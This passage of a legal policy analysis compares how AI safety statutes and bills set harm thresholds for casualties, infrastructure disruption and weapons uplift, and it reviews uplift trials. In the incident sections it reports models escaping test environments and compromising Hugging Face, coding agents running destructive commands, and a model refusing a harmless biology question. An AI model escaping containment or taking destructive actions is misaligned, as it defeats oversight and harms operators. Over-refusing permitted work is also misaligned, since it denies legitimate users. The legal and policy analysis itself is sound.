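Under SB 3444, a court might well add the deaths in the third case together if one model had carried out all ten attacks, because the bill has no single-incident condition and no time limit. The developer would then argue for a total of 120 deaths, since that could bring it within the bill's limit on liability, while the families would argue for ten separate incidents.

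### Reasons for a high threshold

Supporters of a high threshold argue that new law should address harms that existing law handles badly. In testimony to the U.S. Senate, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argued that existing liability law will in some respects work well for AI, by compensating victims and encouraging safer products. But it expected the law to do too little to deter criminal misuse, such as work on biological weapons or attacks on energy systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the ARCH Act, argues that a single failure of a frontier model could also do more harm than any victim, business user or insurer could absorb. For example, a hospital's insurer can pay for one death from a wrong dose, but probably not for a thousand at once.

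This is a good argument for some special rule for disasters, but a weaker one for a sharp line at 51 casualties, because the number of victims is only a rough guide to how well existing law works. Proving the developer's part in the crime is the same problem whether someone uses a model to poison three people or 300, and ordinary negligence law handles both cases badly.

A numerical threshold also gives developers more certainty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of a proposed federal framework for frontier AI, objected that the framework's rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk", a term it leaves undefined. The institute compared the framework to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. "More than 50 people" is clearer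 than "severe", but a developer must still judge what makes an injury serious and a risk material.

High thresholds also keep the burden on developers low, which has helped win votes. After the veto of SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" centered on transparency. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the federal FRONTIER Act would protect against catastrophic risk, give developers "clear rules of the road" and keep the United States ahead in AI.

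The exact threshold for victims may also matter little in a law about planning. A developer testing whether its model could help someone spread a deadly virus does not need to know whether the threshold is 50 victims or 100, because a successful attack could kill far more than 100. The threshold matters most for accidents and cyberattacks, which can cause serious but not enormous harm, and for any legal consequence that depends on counting the victims afterward.

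### What a high threshold leaves out

The main worry about a high threshold is that the government will act too late. If the law defines a risk, a regulator can act on good evidence that 51 casualties are likely, before they occur. But such evidence is hard to get before something has gone badly wrong. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note from November, observes that none of the incidents that leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists several kinds of recent incidents, including test models that escaped their isolated environments and coding agents that ran destructive commands on live data. An official who must show a risk of mass casualties would have to argue that these smaller failures are signs of a much larger one.

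The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by using different thresholds for different purposes. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary, points out that three of the bill's four types of reportable incident require no harm. The bill's strongest powers, including an emergency power to suspend a model, apply only to catastrophic risk. The commentary's guess is that the sponsors set the thresholds about as low as they thought they could get away with. It is reasonable to demand much stronger grounds for a suspension than for a report, because a needless report takes up some of a developer's staff time, while a needless suspension could cut off millions of users.

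A sharp threshold also gives lawyers a reason to dispute the number of deaths and injuries. If 45 people have died and eight others are in hospital, the legal position under SB 53 may depend on whether six of the eight have "serious" injuries. Both sides would pay medical experts to settle that question, even though it has nothing to do with how careful the developer was. Under SB 3444, the developer could be the side arguing for the higher count.

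A casualty threshold this high excludes some harms. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) mentions two lawsuits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, each over the suicide of one teenager who had formed a close attachment to a chatbot. The article also describes the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025 that would let a single injured consumer sue and would count mental anguish and emotional distress as harm.

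Psychological harm is mostly absent from the threshold statutes. The ARCH Act covers only physical injury and illness. The other texts do not expressly limit "serious injury" to bodily injury, but a court would probably read it that way because the term appears alongside death. By contrast, another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) lists "severe psychological harm" next to death and physical injury in its definition of a frontier model, which depends partly on the model's capacity to cause harm if it operated without meaningful human control.

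A legislature can reasonably deal with such cases in a separate law. But lawmakers who have passed a statute about AI disasters might consider the subject finished, even though people may more commonly be hurt in incidents that kill one or two at a time.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

The threshold became publicly debated in October 2026. Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft federal bill on frontier AI, and the company confirmed it the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if a federal judge approved and the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1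 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's control. In early November, Baker Botts still described the text as an early, private draft.

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports critics' objections that both figures are high and that a company the bill would regulate wrote them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favorable, and CNA quotes him calling the proposal "pretty reasonable", though "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The figures don't make the draft weaker, because both bills use the same ones, but its list of routes is shorter. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the crimes of murder, assault, extortion and theft.

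Anthropic responded publicly in general terms. A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft contained proposals from the company's "Advanced AI Framework", published earlier in the year, and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". The News International reported that the company also called the policies "sensible".

A more specific defense is that the figures are not Anthropic's own. Business Today and Baker Botts both trace the language to California law, and SB 53 uses the same two numbers. The threshold is also for blocking a model, not for suing its developer. According to the press accounts, the draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. None of the accounts mentions a bar on compensation claims, so the families in all three warehouse cases could presumably still sue for negligence.

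The figures come from California, but SB 53 and Anthropic's draft use them for different purposes. In SB 53, they determine which risks a developer must plan for and disclose, and the law gives the state no power to halt a model. Anthropic's draft would give the federal government that power, but only where the risk meets the figures and is also imminent. The federal government could therefore do more than California can, but it would need stronger evidence to act than California requires before a developer has to plan.

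A federal bill described by FindLaw would set a much lower threshold. Officials could slow or shut down a model after it had caused ten or more deaths or more than $100 million in damage. They could also act if the model tried to hide its abilities or was clearly out of control, even if it had hurt no one. Each of the three warehouse cases would meet the bill's threshold, and in the third case the first attack alone would be enough.

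## Disruption of critical infrastructure

A long power cut can harm hundreds of thousands of people without killing anyone or damaging much property. Thresholds for casualties and property damage are a poor measure of this harm because most of the loss is business that never took place. Some drafters have therefore listed disruption of critical infrastructure as a separate harm. They must then decide which systems are critical and how severe a disruption must be to qualify.

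### Which systems are critical

American drafters often borrow the definition of critical infrastructure that Congress wrote in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks (*Critical infrastructures protection*, 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e)). It covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or national public health or safety.

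Officials have struggled to decide what counts as critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a federal database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City listed subway stations separately. Congress then ordered a shorter priority list, which had 1,404 entries in May 2021. That list is classified, so a developer or a victim could not use it to check whether a particular substation counts.

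The European definition is broader. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), known as the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, network or system, or part of one, that is "necessary for the provision of an essential service". An essential service is one crucial for vital functions of society, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. The EU AI Act adopts this definition.

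A substation that supplies one town of 20,000 people probably qualifies as critical infrastructure in Europe, but it would be hard to call vital to the United States. Tsalidis's model bill, the ARCH Act, addresses this by also covering assets whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on the enacting state.

### Three American approaches

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered infrastructure only as the target of a cyberattack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a model had cut off a city's water by running a treatment plant badly, this provision would not have applied, regardless of how long the outage lasted. The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), a bill filed that January, follows SB 1047 closely. It would raise the damage threshold each year in line with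 consumer prices in Boston and let the attorney general decide which other grave harms are of comparable severity.

SB 53, the law that California did enact, has no separate category for infrastructure. It judges an attack on a regional power grid as it would an attack on any other target, by the casualties and property damage. A California Assembly analysis written after SB 1047 warned legislators that a frontier model could "become autonomous and disrupt critical infrastructure". SB 53 covers such a disruption only if it also causes enough deaths, injuries or property damage. A week without power in a cold winter might meet that threshold, but the loss of card payments for a week almost certainly would not.

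Under the ARCH Act, "significant disruption" of critical infrastructure is enough by itself, with no minimum for deaths, damage or duration. The bill does not define "significant". The word "debilitating" in the definition of critical infrastructure doesn't help a court assess an actual disruption, because it describes what would happen if the asset were lost. A major power station is plainly critical, but a court would still have to decide whether a ten-minute fault there is significant.

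A court could look for guidance in the U.S. Code, from which the ARCH Act borrows. The Code declares it national policy that disruptions be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable", and do as little harm as possible to the economy, public services and national security. A developer could therefore argue that Congress was prepared to tolerate a brief, local, manageable outage. The European directive has more precise criteria, including the number of users, the area affected, the duration, the other sectors that depend on the service, and the availability of alternatives. Governments use these criteria to decide which companies to designate as critical, but they would work as well for judging an outage that has already happened. The ARCH Act would be easier to apply if it included similar criteria.

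### "Serious and irreversible" disruption in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure is a "serious incident" if it is both serious and irreversible. The Act sets no threshold for either term, so the European Commission proposed interpretations of both in its draft guidance of September 2025.

The draft's interpretation of "serious" is broad. Its examples include an imminent threat to life, the destruction of key infrastructure, and "disruption in social and economic activities", a phrase that would cover almost any large outage.

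"Irreversible" excludes far more, because engineers restore service within hours or days after most infrastructure failures. The draft's examples are damage that requires rebuilding or destroys specialized equipment that is not readily available, contamination of water, soil or air, and loss of essential records that nobody can reliably reconstruct. A disabled rail junction or power substation counts if repair or replacement would take years, and so does a lost satellite.

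The examples mostly concern the state of equipment and records rather than how long people went without service. If an attack destroys a transformer that takes three years to replace, the disruption may well be irreversible, even if the utility reroutes power by the evening. A software fault that leaves a city dark for ten days but damages nothing probably would not count as an irreversible disruption.

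The AI Act's requirement that a disruption be irreversible makes incident reporting less useful as an early warning system, which is part of its purpose according to the Commission. A reversible outage is often the best warning of an irreversible one. The Commission's draft guidance partly addresses this by asking for an initial report when it is still unclear whether the damage is permanent. Other rules also cover some of what the AI Act leaves out, such as NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, which applies to severe operational disruption whether or not it is reversible. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that, under the draft, companies in sectors with equivalent reporting duties would report infrastructure incidents under those rules and report only violations of fundamental rights under the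 AI Act.

### A three-day power cut

Suppose an AI agent with no human supervision breaks into a utility's control system and cuts off power to a region for three days. No deaths are recorded. Losses total $400 million: $340 million in lost business, $35 million in spoiled food and ruined materials, and $25 million in damage to the utility's equipment.

SB 1047 would not have applied, because even the full $400 million is below its threshold. A fourth day at the same rate would have brought the total to about $530 million, and whether the bill applied would then have depended on whether "damage" includes lost business. The Massachusetts bill, which uses nearly the same words, refers to "damage" in its infrastructure clause but "property damage" in its crimes clause, which is some evidence that the infrastructure clause includes lost business.

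The power cut also falls far outside SB 53, because it causes no casualties and only $60 million of the loss is property damage, against a threshold of more than $1 billion. The ARCH Act would probably apply, since three days without power across a region is hard to describe as insignificant.

Under the EU AI Act, the outage would be serious but reversible, unless some of the damaged equipment would take years to replace. It would probably still count as a serious incident, because the Act also covers serious harm to property, and at least the spoiled food can no longer serve its purpose. Harm to one person's health could also be enough, for instance if a patient was hospitalized because a breathing machine at home lost power.

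The results change little if there is no attacker and the cut happens because an AI system that helps run the grid fails.

| Text and status | Attack by an AI agent | Failure of an AI system that helps run the grid | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | No | Probably not | Losses below $500 million; infrastructure named only as a target of attack |
| SB 53 (California, enacted) | No | No | No casualties; $60 million of property damage |
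| ARCH Act (model bill) | Probably | Probably, if a frontier model caused the failure | "Significant disruption" is enough |
| EU AI Act (enacted) | Probably | Probably | Serious harm to property; the disruption alone is reversible and would not be enough |

### Why lost business is so hard to recover

If no statute gives the region's businesses a claim, they have to rely on ordinary negligence law, where the economic loss rule limits what they can recover. Under this rule, a careless defendant generally does not have to pay for financial loss unless the loss results from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's own property. The details and exceptions vary by state.

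The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows how the rule applies to a power cut. Contractors carelessly damaged a cable, and a steel factory lost power for more than 14 hours. The factory had to remove the metal in its furnace before it solidified, which reduced the metal's value. The court awarded compensation for that damage and for the lost profit on that batch, but not for the lost profit on four further batches that the factory could have made if the power had stayed on.

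American courts often reach similar results. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles had lost customers after a months-long gas leak drove thousands of residents from the area. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover purely economic losses in negligence.

In the example above, a butcher could therefore claim for spoiled meat and the utility for its equipment, but a hairdresser who lost three days' income could not claim. If the developer was careless and lost every suit, it would pay about $60 million, or 15 percent of the total loss.

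The rule has sensible reasons behind it. One mistake can affect incomes across a whole region, and then those of distant suppliers and customers, so it is hard to find a natural limit to liability. Businesses can protect themselves with insurance or a generator. Some of the $340 million is also not a loss to society as a whole, because customers delay their purchases or go to a shop outside the region. But much of it is, and a company that expects to pay for only 15 percent of the harm has too little reason to prevent it.

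The rule limiting recovery for purely economic loss matters more for infrastructure disruption than for any other safety harm. A person injured by a weapon has a bodily injury, and a company whose files are wiped in an attack can at least argue that it has lost property, but the typical victim of an infrastructure failure has lost only income. Lost income also tends not to count toward statutory property thresholds, so a disruption can be too small for the special statute while its losses remain mostly unrecoverable under ordinary law.

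Legislatures can change this. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which lets people recover profits lost because of an oil spill even if they did not own the polluted property. The ARCH Act has no comparable provision. The hairdresser would argue that the bill makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm", that the disruption is itself the harm, and that her lost income is part of it. A developer would reply that only the utility suffered the disruption, and that the bill declares frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", under which strict liability has traditionally covered physical harm to people and property. Drafters should settle the point in the bill rather than leave it to a court, because $340 million is at stake in a fairly modest case.

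The bill is clearer about public enforcement. It normally caps civil penalties at $5 million per violation but removes the cap for infrastructure disruption. A state could make the developer pay an amount closer to the cost of the disruption, though the bill does not direct any of that money to the businesses that suffered losses.

### When an AI system simply fails

The American definitions mostly cover attacks and systems escaping control, but a system can also fail in ordinary use. A model might misread sensor data and disconnect a working power line, or a hospital's scheduling system might go down and halt surgery for two days. SB 53 would exclude both unless the failure also fell under one of its listed routes, such as evasion of control. In Europe, the draft incident guidance expressly lists temporary downtime and large drops in accuracy as malfunctions that can lead to a serious incident.

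European law also imposes duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, before anything fails. The category includes safety components of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give "safety component" a narrow meaning. Under the draft, software that detects anomalies in grid stability is high-risk, but software that forecasts electricity demand is not if other systems handle the core safety functions, even though a bad forecast can leave a grid short of power.

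The user must also be a company that its government has designated as a critical entity. The company does not have to tell its AI supplier that it has been designated, and can instead require compliance in its purchasing documents. The duties for this category were postponed and now start on December 2, 2027. Hospitals are not on the list, though AI in a medical device can be high-risk under separate provisions. The duties fall mainly on the company that supplies the finished system, which may be a specialist software firm that has licensed a frontier model from someone else.

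The operator usually has more control than the developer over an ordinary failure, which bears on who should answer for it. A utility decides what the model may do without approval, whether staff can take over by hand, and how much spare capacity to keep. The developer may not know that its model is helping to run a grid. The Congressional Research Service describes a long shift in infrastructure policy toward resilience, which means designing the whole system so that no single component is critical. Unlike a model developer, an operator can design its system this way.

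The developer has more control than the operator over two kinds of failure. The first is a fault that the operator has no practical way to find, such as a change in behavior after an unannounced update. The ARCH Act's findings assert more broadly that developers use contracts to shift liability onto customers who have little ability to test the models. The second is a fault that affects many operators at once. For example, 30 utilities might each reasonably plan to borrow power from their neighbors if their software fails, but those plans would be useless if all 30 used the same model and it failed everywhere at the same time.

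The ARCH Act treats these cases alike. It would make the developer strictly liable for every significant disruption its model causes and exempt independent operators from liability under the act. An operator that had removed its manual controls to save money would remain liable only under other law, where the economic loss rule would block many of its customers' claims. A better rule might make the developer liable for hidden and widespread faults and leave the operator responsible for the rest.

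Shutting down a model as a precaution can also disrupt a hospital that depends on it, just as an attack or a bug can. The Massachusetts Senate bill would require developers to be able to shut their models down promptly, but their safety plans would have to account for the disruption to critical infrastructure that a shutdown might cause.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a failure involves several AI systems. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticize the Commission's draft for assuming that one system causes each incident. In their hypothetical example, false data fed into networked AI systems that control a power grid could set off a chain of outages. Each system might respond reasonably to the others, and an investigator might find no single malfunction to report.

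### Evidence from incidents so far

In the best-known recent case, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models (Bastians and Herbosch, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to European regulators. The case shows that models can break into real computer systems without anyone asking them to. But Hugging Face is infrastructure only in a looser sense, since it does not supply power, water or medical care, and an American court would probably not consider it vital to the nation.

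Baker Botts pointed out that the laboratories' recent disclosures include no large disaster, but this is weak evidence about accidental infrastructure failures. A utility may report a fault in its control software without mentioning that a model was involved, and the model's developer may never hear of it.

Older automation gives a better idea of the possible scale. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and nearly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within minutes. Prices mostly recovered the same day, so the disruption would be hard to call irreversible. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centers. Neither event involved a frontier model, but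 the CrowdStrike failure is the closer parallel to a faulty model update because one supplier's mistake reached thousands of organizations before any of them could test it.

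## Biological and other weapons

An infrastructure failure can happen without anyone intending it, but a weapons attack needs a person who wants to do harm. The model's part is to help that person, and legislators have described the help in three ways:

- SB 53 (California, enacted) and the amended RAISE Act (New York, enacted) refer to a model giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon, whether chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear.
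- The original RAISE Act (New York, signed, then replaced) and SB 3444 (Illinois, bill) refer to harm "caused or materially enabled" through the "creation or use" of such a weapon.
- The FRONTIER Act (federal, pending bill) refers to "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing one of these weapons or a cyber weapon.

The Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444* (2026), so the bill may not advance any further.

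### What kind of help counts

SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help. A model that answers a virologist's question as well as a good colleague would has provided such assistance, even if the virologist gains little from it. Teaching an amateur what any trained technician knows may not qualify, though the amateur gains much more. How much difference the help makes matters only under another part of the definition, which requires a material contribution to the loss.

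"Materially enabled" sets no minimum level of skill for the help, so even elementary help is enough if it mattered to the outcome. An early New York State Senate draft of the original RAISE Act measured more directly how much difference the developer made. It would have held a developer responsible for harm by another person only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. This test is close to what researchers call uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

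The federal phrase depends on whether the help is available elsewhere, regardless of its quality. Advice on why a user's own experiment failed is almost never publicly available, because nobody else has seen the experiment. Fairly simple advice of this kind could therefore count under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53.

"Use" is also wider than "release". If someone who has stolen a chemical weapon uses a model to learn how to get it past a checkpoint, the model has helped with the weapon's use but arguably not its release. "Release" fits a gas or a virus better than a nuclear bomb, although a court would probably interpret the word broadly enough to cover a detonation.

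None of the three phrases covers ordinary explosives. If a model helped someone build a truck bomb that killed 120 people, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not apply. SB 3444 might, because its list of crimes includes aiding and abetting, but only if the model had acted with "no meaningful human intervention". A chatbot answering an attacker's questions one at a time probably does not meet that condition.

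### Information that is already public

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act exclude risk from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of any size). SB 3444 and the original RAISE Act do not have this exclusion.

Without the exclusion, a cautious developer might treat the contents of a textbook as a catastrophic risk and refuse ordinary scientific questions. This already happens to some extent. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a harmless question about preparing patient samples that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 answered it, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A molecular biologist scored the best open-weight answer at 85 percent and the Opus 5 answer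 at 75 percent.

Developers also argue in their defense that the information is already public. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts described alarming answers from several chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. But David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one of the chatbots, said it had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask".

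His remark points to the main objection to the exclusion, which is that a model can help a great deal without revealing any secrets. It can pick the reliable sources out of thousands, put the steps in order and correct the user's mistakes. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, sees a stark difference between typing a question to get all the information combined and searching for the pieces yourself, which would probably fail.

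The wording of the exclusion can be read to support his point. If the relevant facts are scattered across 40 papers, three of which are wrong, an ordered and corrected summary is arguably not in a "substantially similar form" to anything public. The exclusion also covers only "information". A model that examines a user's failed experiment and identifies the mistake has provided a service, and no public source contains the answer. A developer would reply that every answer combines facts in a new order, so under this reading the exclusion would cover almost nothing. A court might reasonably ask whether the user could have assembled the same answer from public sources with ordinary effort.

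The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act contains both the exclusion and the requirement that the assistance be "not publicly available", but only the exclusion disregards what other AI models can provide. If a free open-weight model gives the same dangerous help as a developer's new model, the exclusion does not apply, but the help is arguably "publicly available" and therefore outside the definition. A developer could also argue that its own model's help becomes publicly available once it releases the model to everyone. A court would probably reject that argument because it would defeat the purpose of the provision, but Congress could easily add the exclusion's wording about other AI models to the requirement.

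Specialized biology models also fit these American laws poorly. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a relatively small model trained on genetic or structural data can design new toxins or viruses that infect bacteria. Training such a model can take far fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case its developer owes no duties under these laws. It is probably not a foundation model either, because its output is not general. If a specialized tool is free online, a frontier developer could cite the tool's output as a public source and claim the exclusion for similar output from its own model.

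### Evidence of uplift

The easiest evidence to collect comes from testing a model by itself. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent without human help. These scores are good evidence that a model can give expert-level assistance, but weaker evidence of uplift, because novices who took the test with a model's help scored only 28 percent.

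A better method is to compare people with models to people without them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) did this on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite safeguards.

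An attacker has to do more than answer questions correctly, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) moved the comparison into a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

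Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. In the group with models, 4 of 77 participants (5.2 percent) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant when the researchers counted all participants. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models than of the internet group reached the step.

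Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI access made people less likely to succeed. The estimated probability that AI access helped at all was about 86 percent.

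The main result does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and at the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, since the interval makes anything above about 2.6 times unlikely for novices using the models of that time.

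### What the trial can show about 2026 models

The trial cannot provide an estimate for current models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of "worst-case frontier risk" and point out that both the models and people's skill in using them are changing quickly. Other limits could make the trial overstate the risk, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, as a real attacker would.

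How much the results still matter depends on why participants failed. If the obstacle was manual skill, which people learn by practice and demonstration, a better chatbot might change little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. They also found that the 2026 models were more accurate than the mid-2025 ones. More accurate models would remove at least that obstacle, so the trial is less reassuring than it looked in February.

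Other recent evidence suggests that substantial obstacles remain. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Neither study examined novices, and no one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

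### From an average to one attacker

A court in a compensation case would want to know about one particular attacker rather than the average novice. American courts have faced a similar problem in drug and chemical cases, where patients can rarely show directly what caused their illness. Some courts require evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk, the threshold above which a given patient's illness more likely than not came from the exposure.

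The same arithmetic applies to uplift. If a model multiplies the success rate by R, the share of successful attackers who would have failed without it is (R − 1)/R. At the trial's central estimate of 1.42, this share is about 30 percent, well short of "more likely than not". At the top of the interval, 2.62, it is about 62 percent. The calculation assumes that the attacker resembles the trial's participants and that the model never turns a success into a failure. Experts on both sides would dispute those assumptions.

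Evidence about the individual attacker could be much stronger than any average. A conversation log might show that the attacker was stuck for weeks until the model identified a mistake, or that the attacker had asked only for a summary of a textbook chapter.

SB 53 doesn't require this kind of proof, because it deals with risk and applies even if no one has been harmed. Suppose the chance of a successful attack with more than 50 casualties were 1 in 1,000 a year without a model. If a model multiplied that chance by 1.42, it would add about 1 in 2,400 a year. That uplift would be too small to win a compensation case, but it could still be a material risk under SB 53, depending on how many people are attempting attacks and how many an attack would kill.

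### Company thresholds and who holds the evidence

Developers often take precautions on weaker evidence than a court would need. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is a much lower standard than finding such help likely.

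Anthropic's published safety policy uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and much more capable groups. They differ from the statutory phrases in what they measure:

| Standard | Who gets the help | Help required | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (company policy) | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining and deploying a known weapon | Catastrophic |
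| CB-2 (company policy) | Capable groups, such as teams with expert support and moderate resources | Significant help in making or obtaining and deploying a novel weapon | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| SB 53 (enacted) | Anyone | "Expert-level" help in creation or release | More than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property |
| FRONTIER Act (pending bill) | Anyone | Help that is "not publicly available" in development or release | Same as SB 53 |

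A model could meet neither company threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. For example, it might give a trained chemist decisive help with a known agent that could kill 60 people, but be too technical to help anyone less qualified. This case would not fit CB-1, because the chemist has more than basic training, or CB-2, because 60 deaths are far below its scale. The thresholds also leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, which both statutory phrases cover.

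SB 53 gives a company's own thresholds some legal force, since a large developer must publish its approach to them and follow it. But the developer chooses the thresholds, runs or commissions most of the tests, and can redact the published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety. Test results on biological weapons are an obvious candidate for redaction. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, and incident reports to the state are exempt from public records requests.

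The early draft of the original RAISE Act would have required a developer to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as it deployed the model plus five years. The amended act requires published summaries instead. SB 3444 would also allow high-level summaries with redactions, even though it would protect developers from lawsuits in return.

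A victim's lawyers could demand internal test results and conversation logs once a lawsuit had begun, but they might first need to persuade a judge, without that evidence, that the claim was plausible. Independent experts could test the public version of the model, but its safeguards might hide what it could do without them. If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, the developer would have no logs. The Hong trial is valuable partly because its results do not depend on a developer's account of its own model, although the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

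### A risk at release, a harm only after a crime

A regulator can ask about a weapons risk as soon as a developer releases a model, but a victim has no claim until someone decides to commit a crime and succeeds. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

The risk therefore depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack as well as on what the model can do. Developers can measure the model's capabilities, but they know little about how many people have both the motive and the means. David Manheim, the founder of a nonprofit that studies extreme risks, told Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism. In the same article, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that many people might still kill on a large scale if it were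 easy. A developer could cite Manheim to argue that a risk is immaterial, while a regulator could cite Amodei to argue that it is material.

After an attack, the developer would also argue that the criminal is responsible. The amended RAISE Act expressly preserves this argument.

### An accident in a legitimate laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory uses a frontier model to plan vaccine research. The model gives expert-level advice but makes a mistake about containment, and a pathogen escapes and kills 60 people. Laboratory leaks are "not uncommon", according to a *BMJ* article summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

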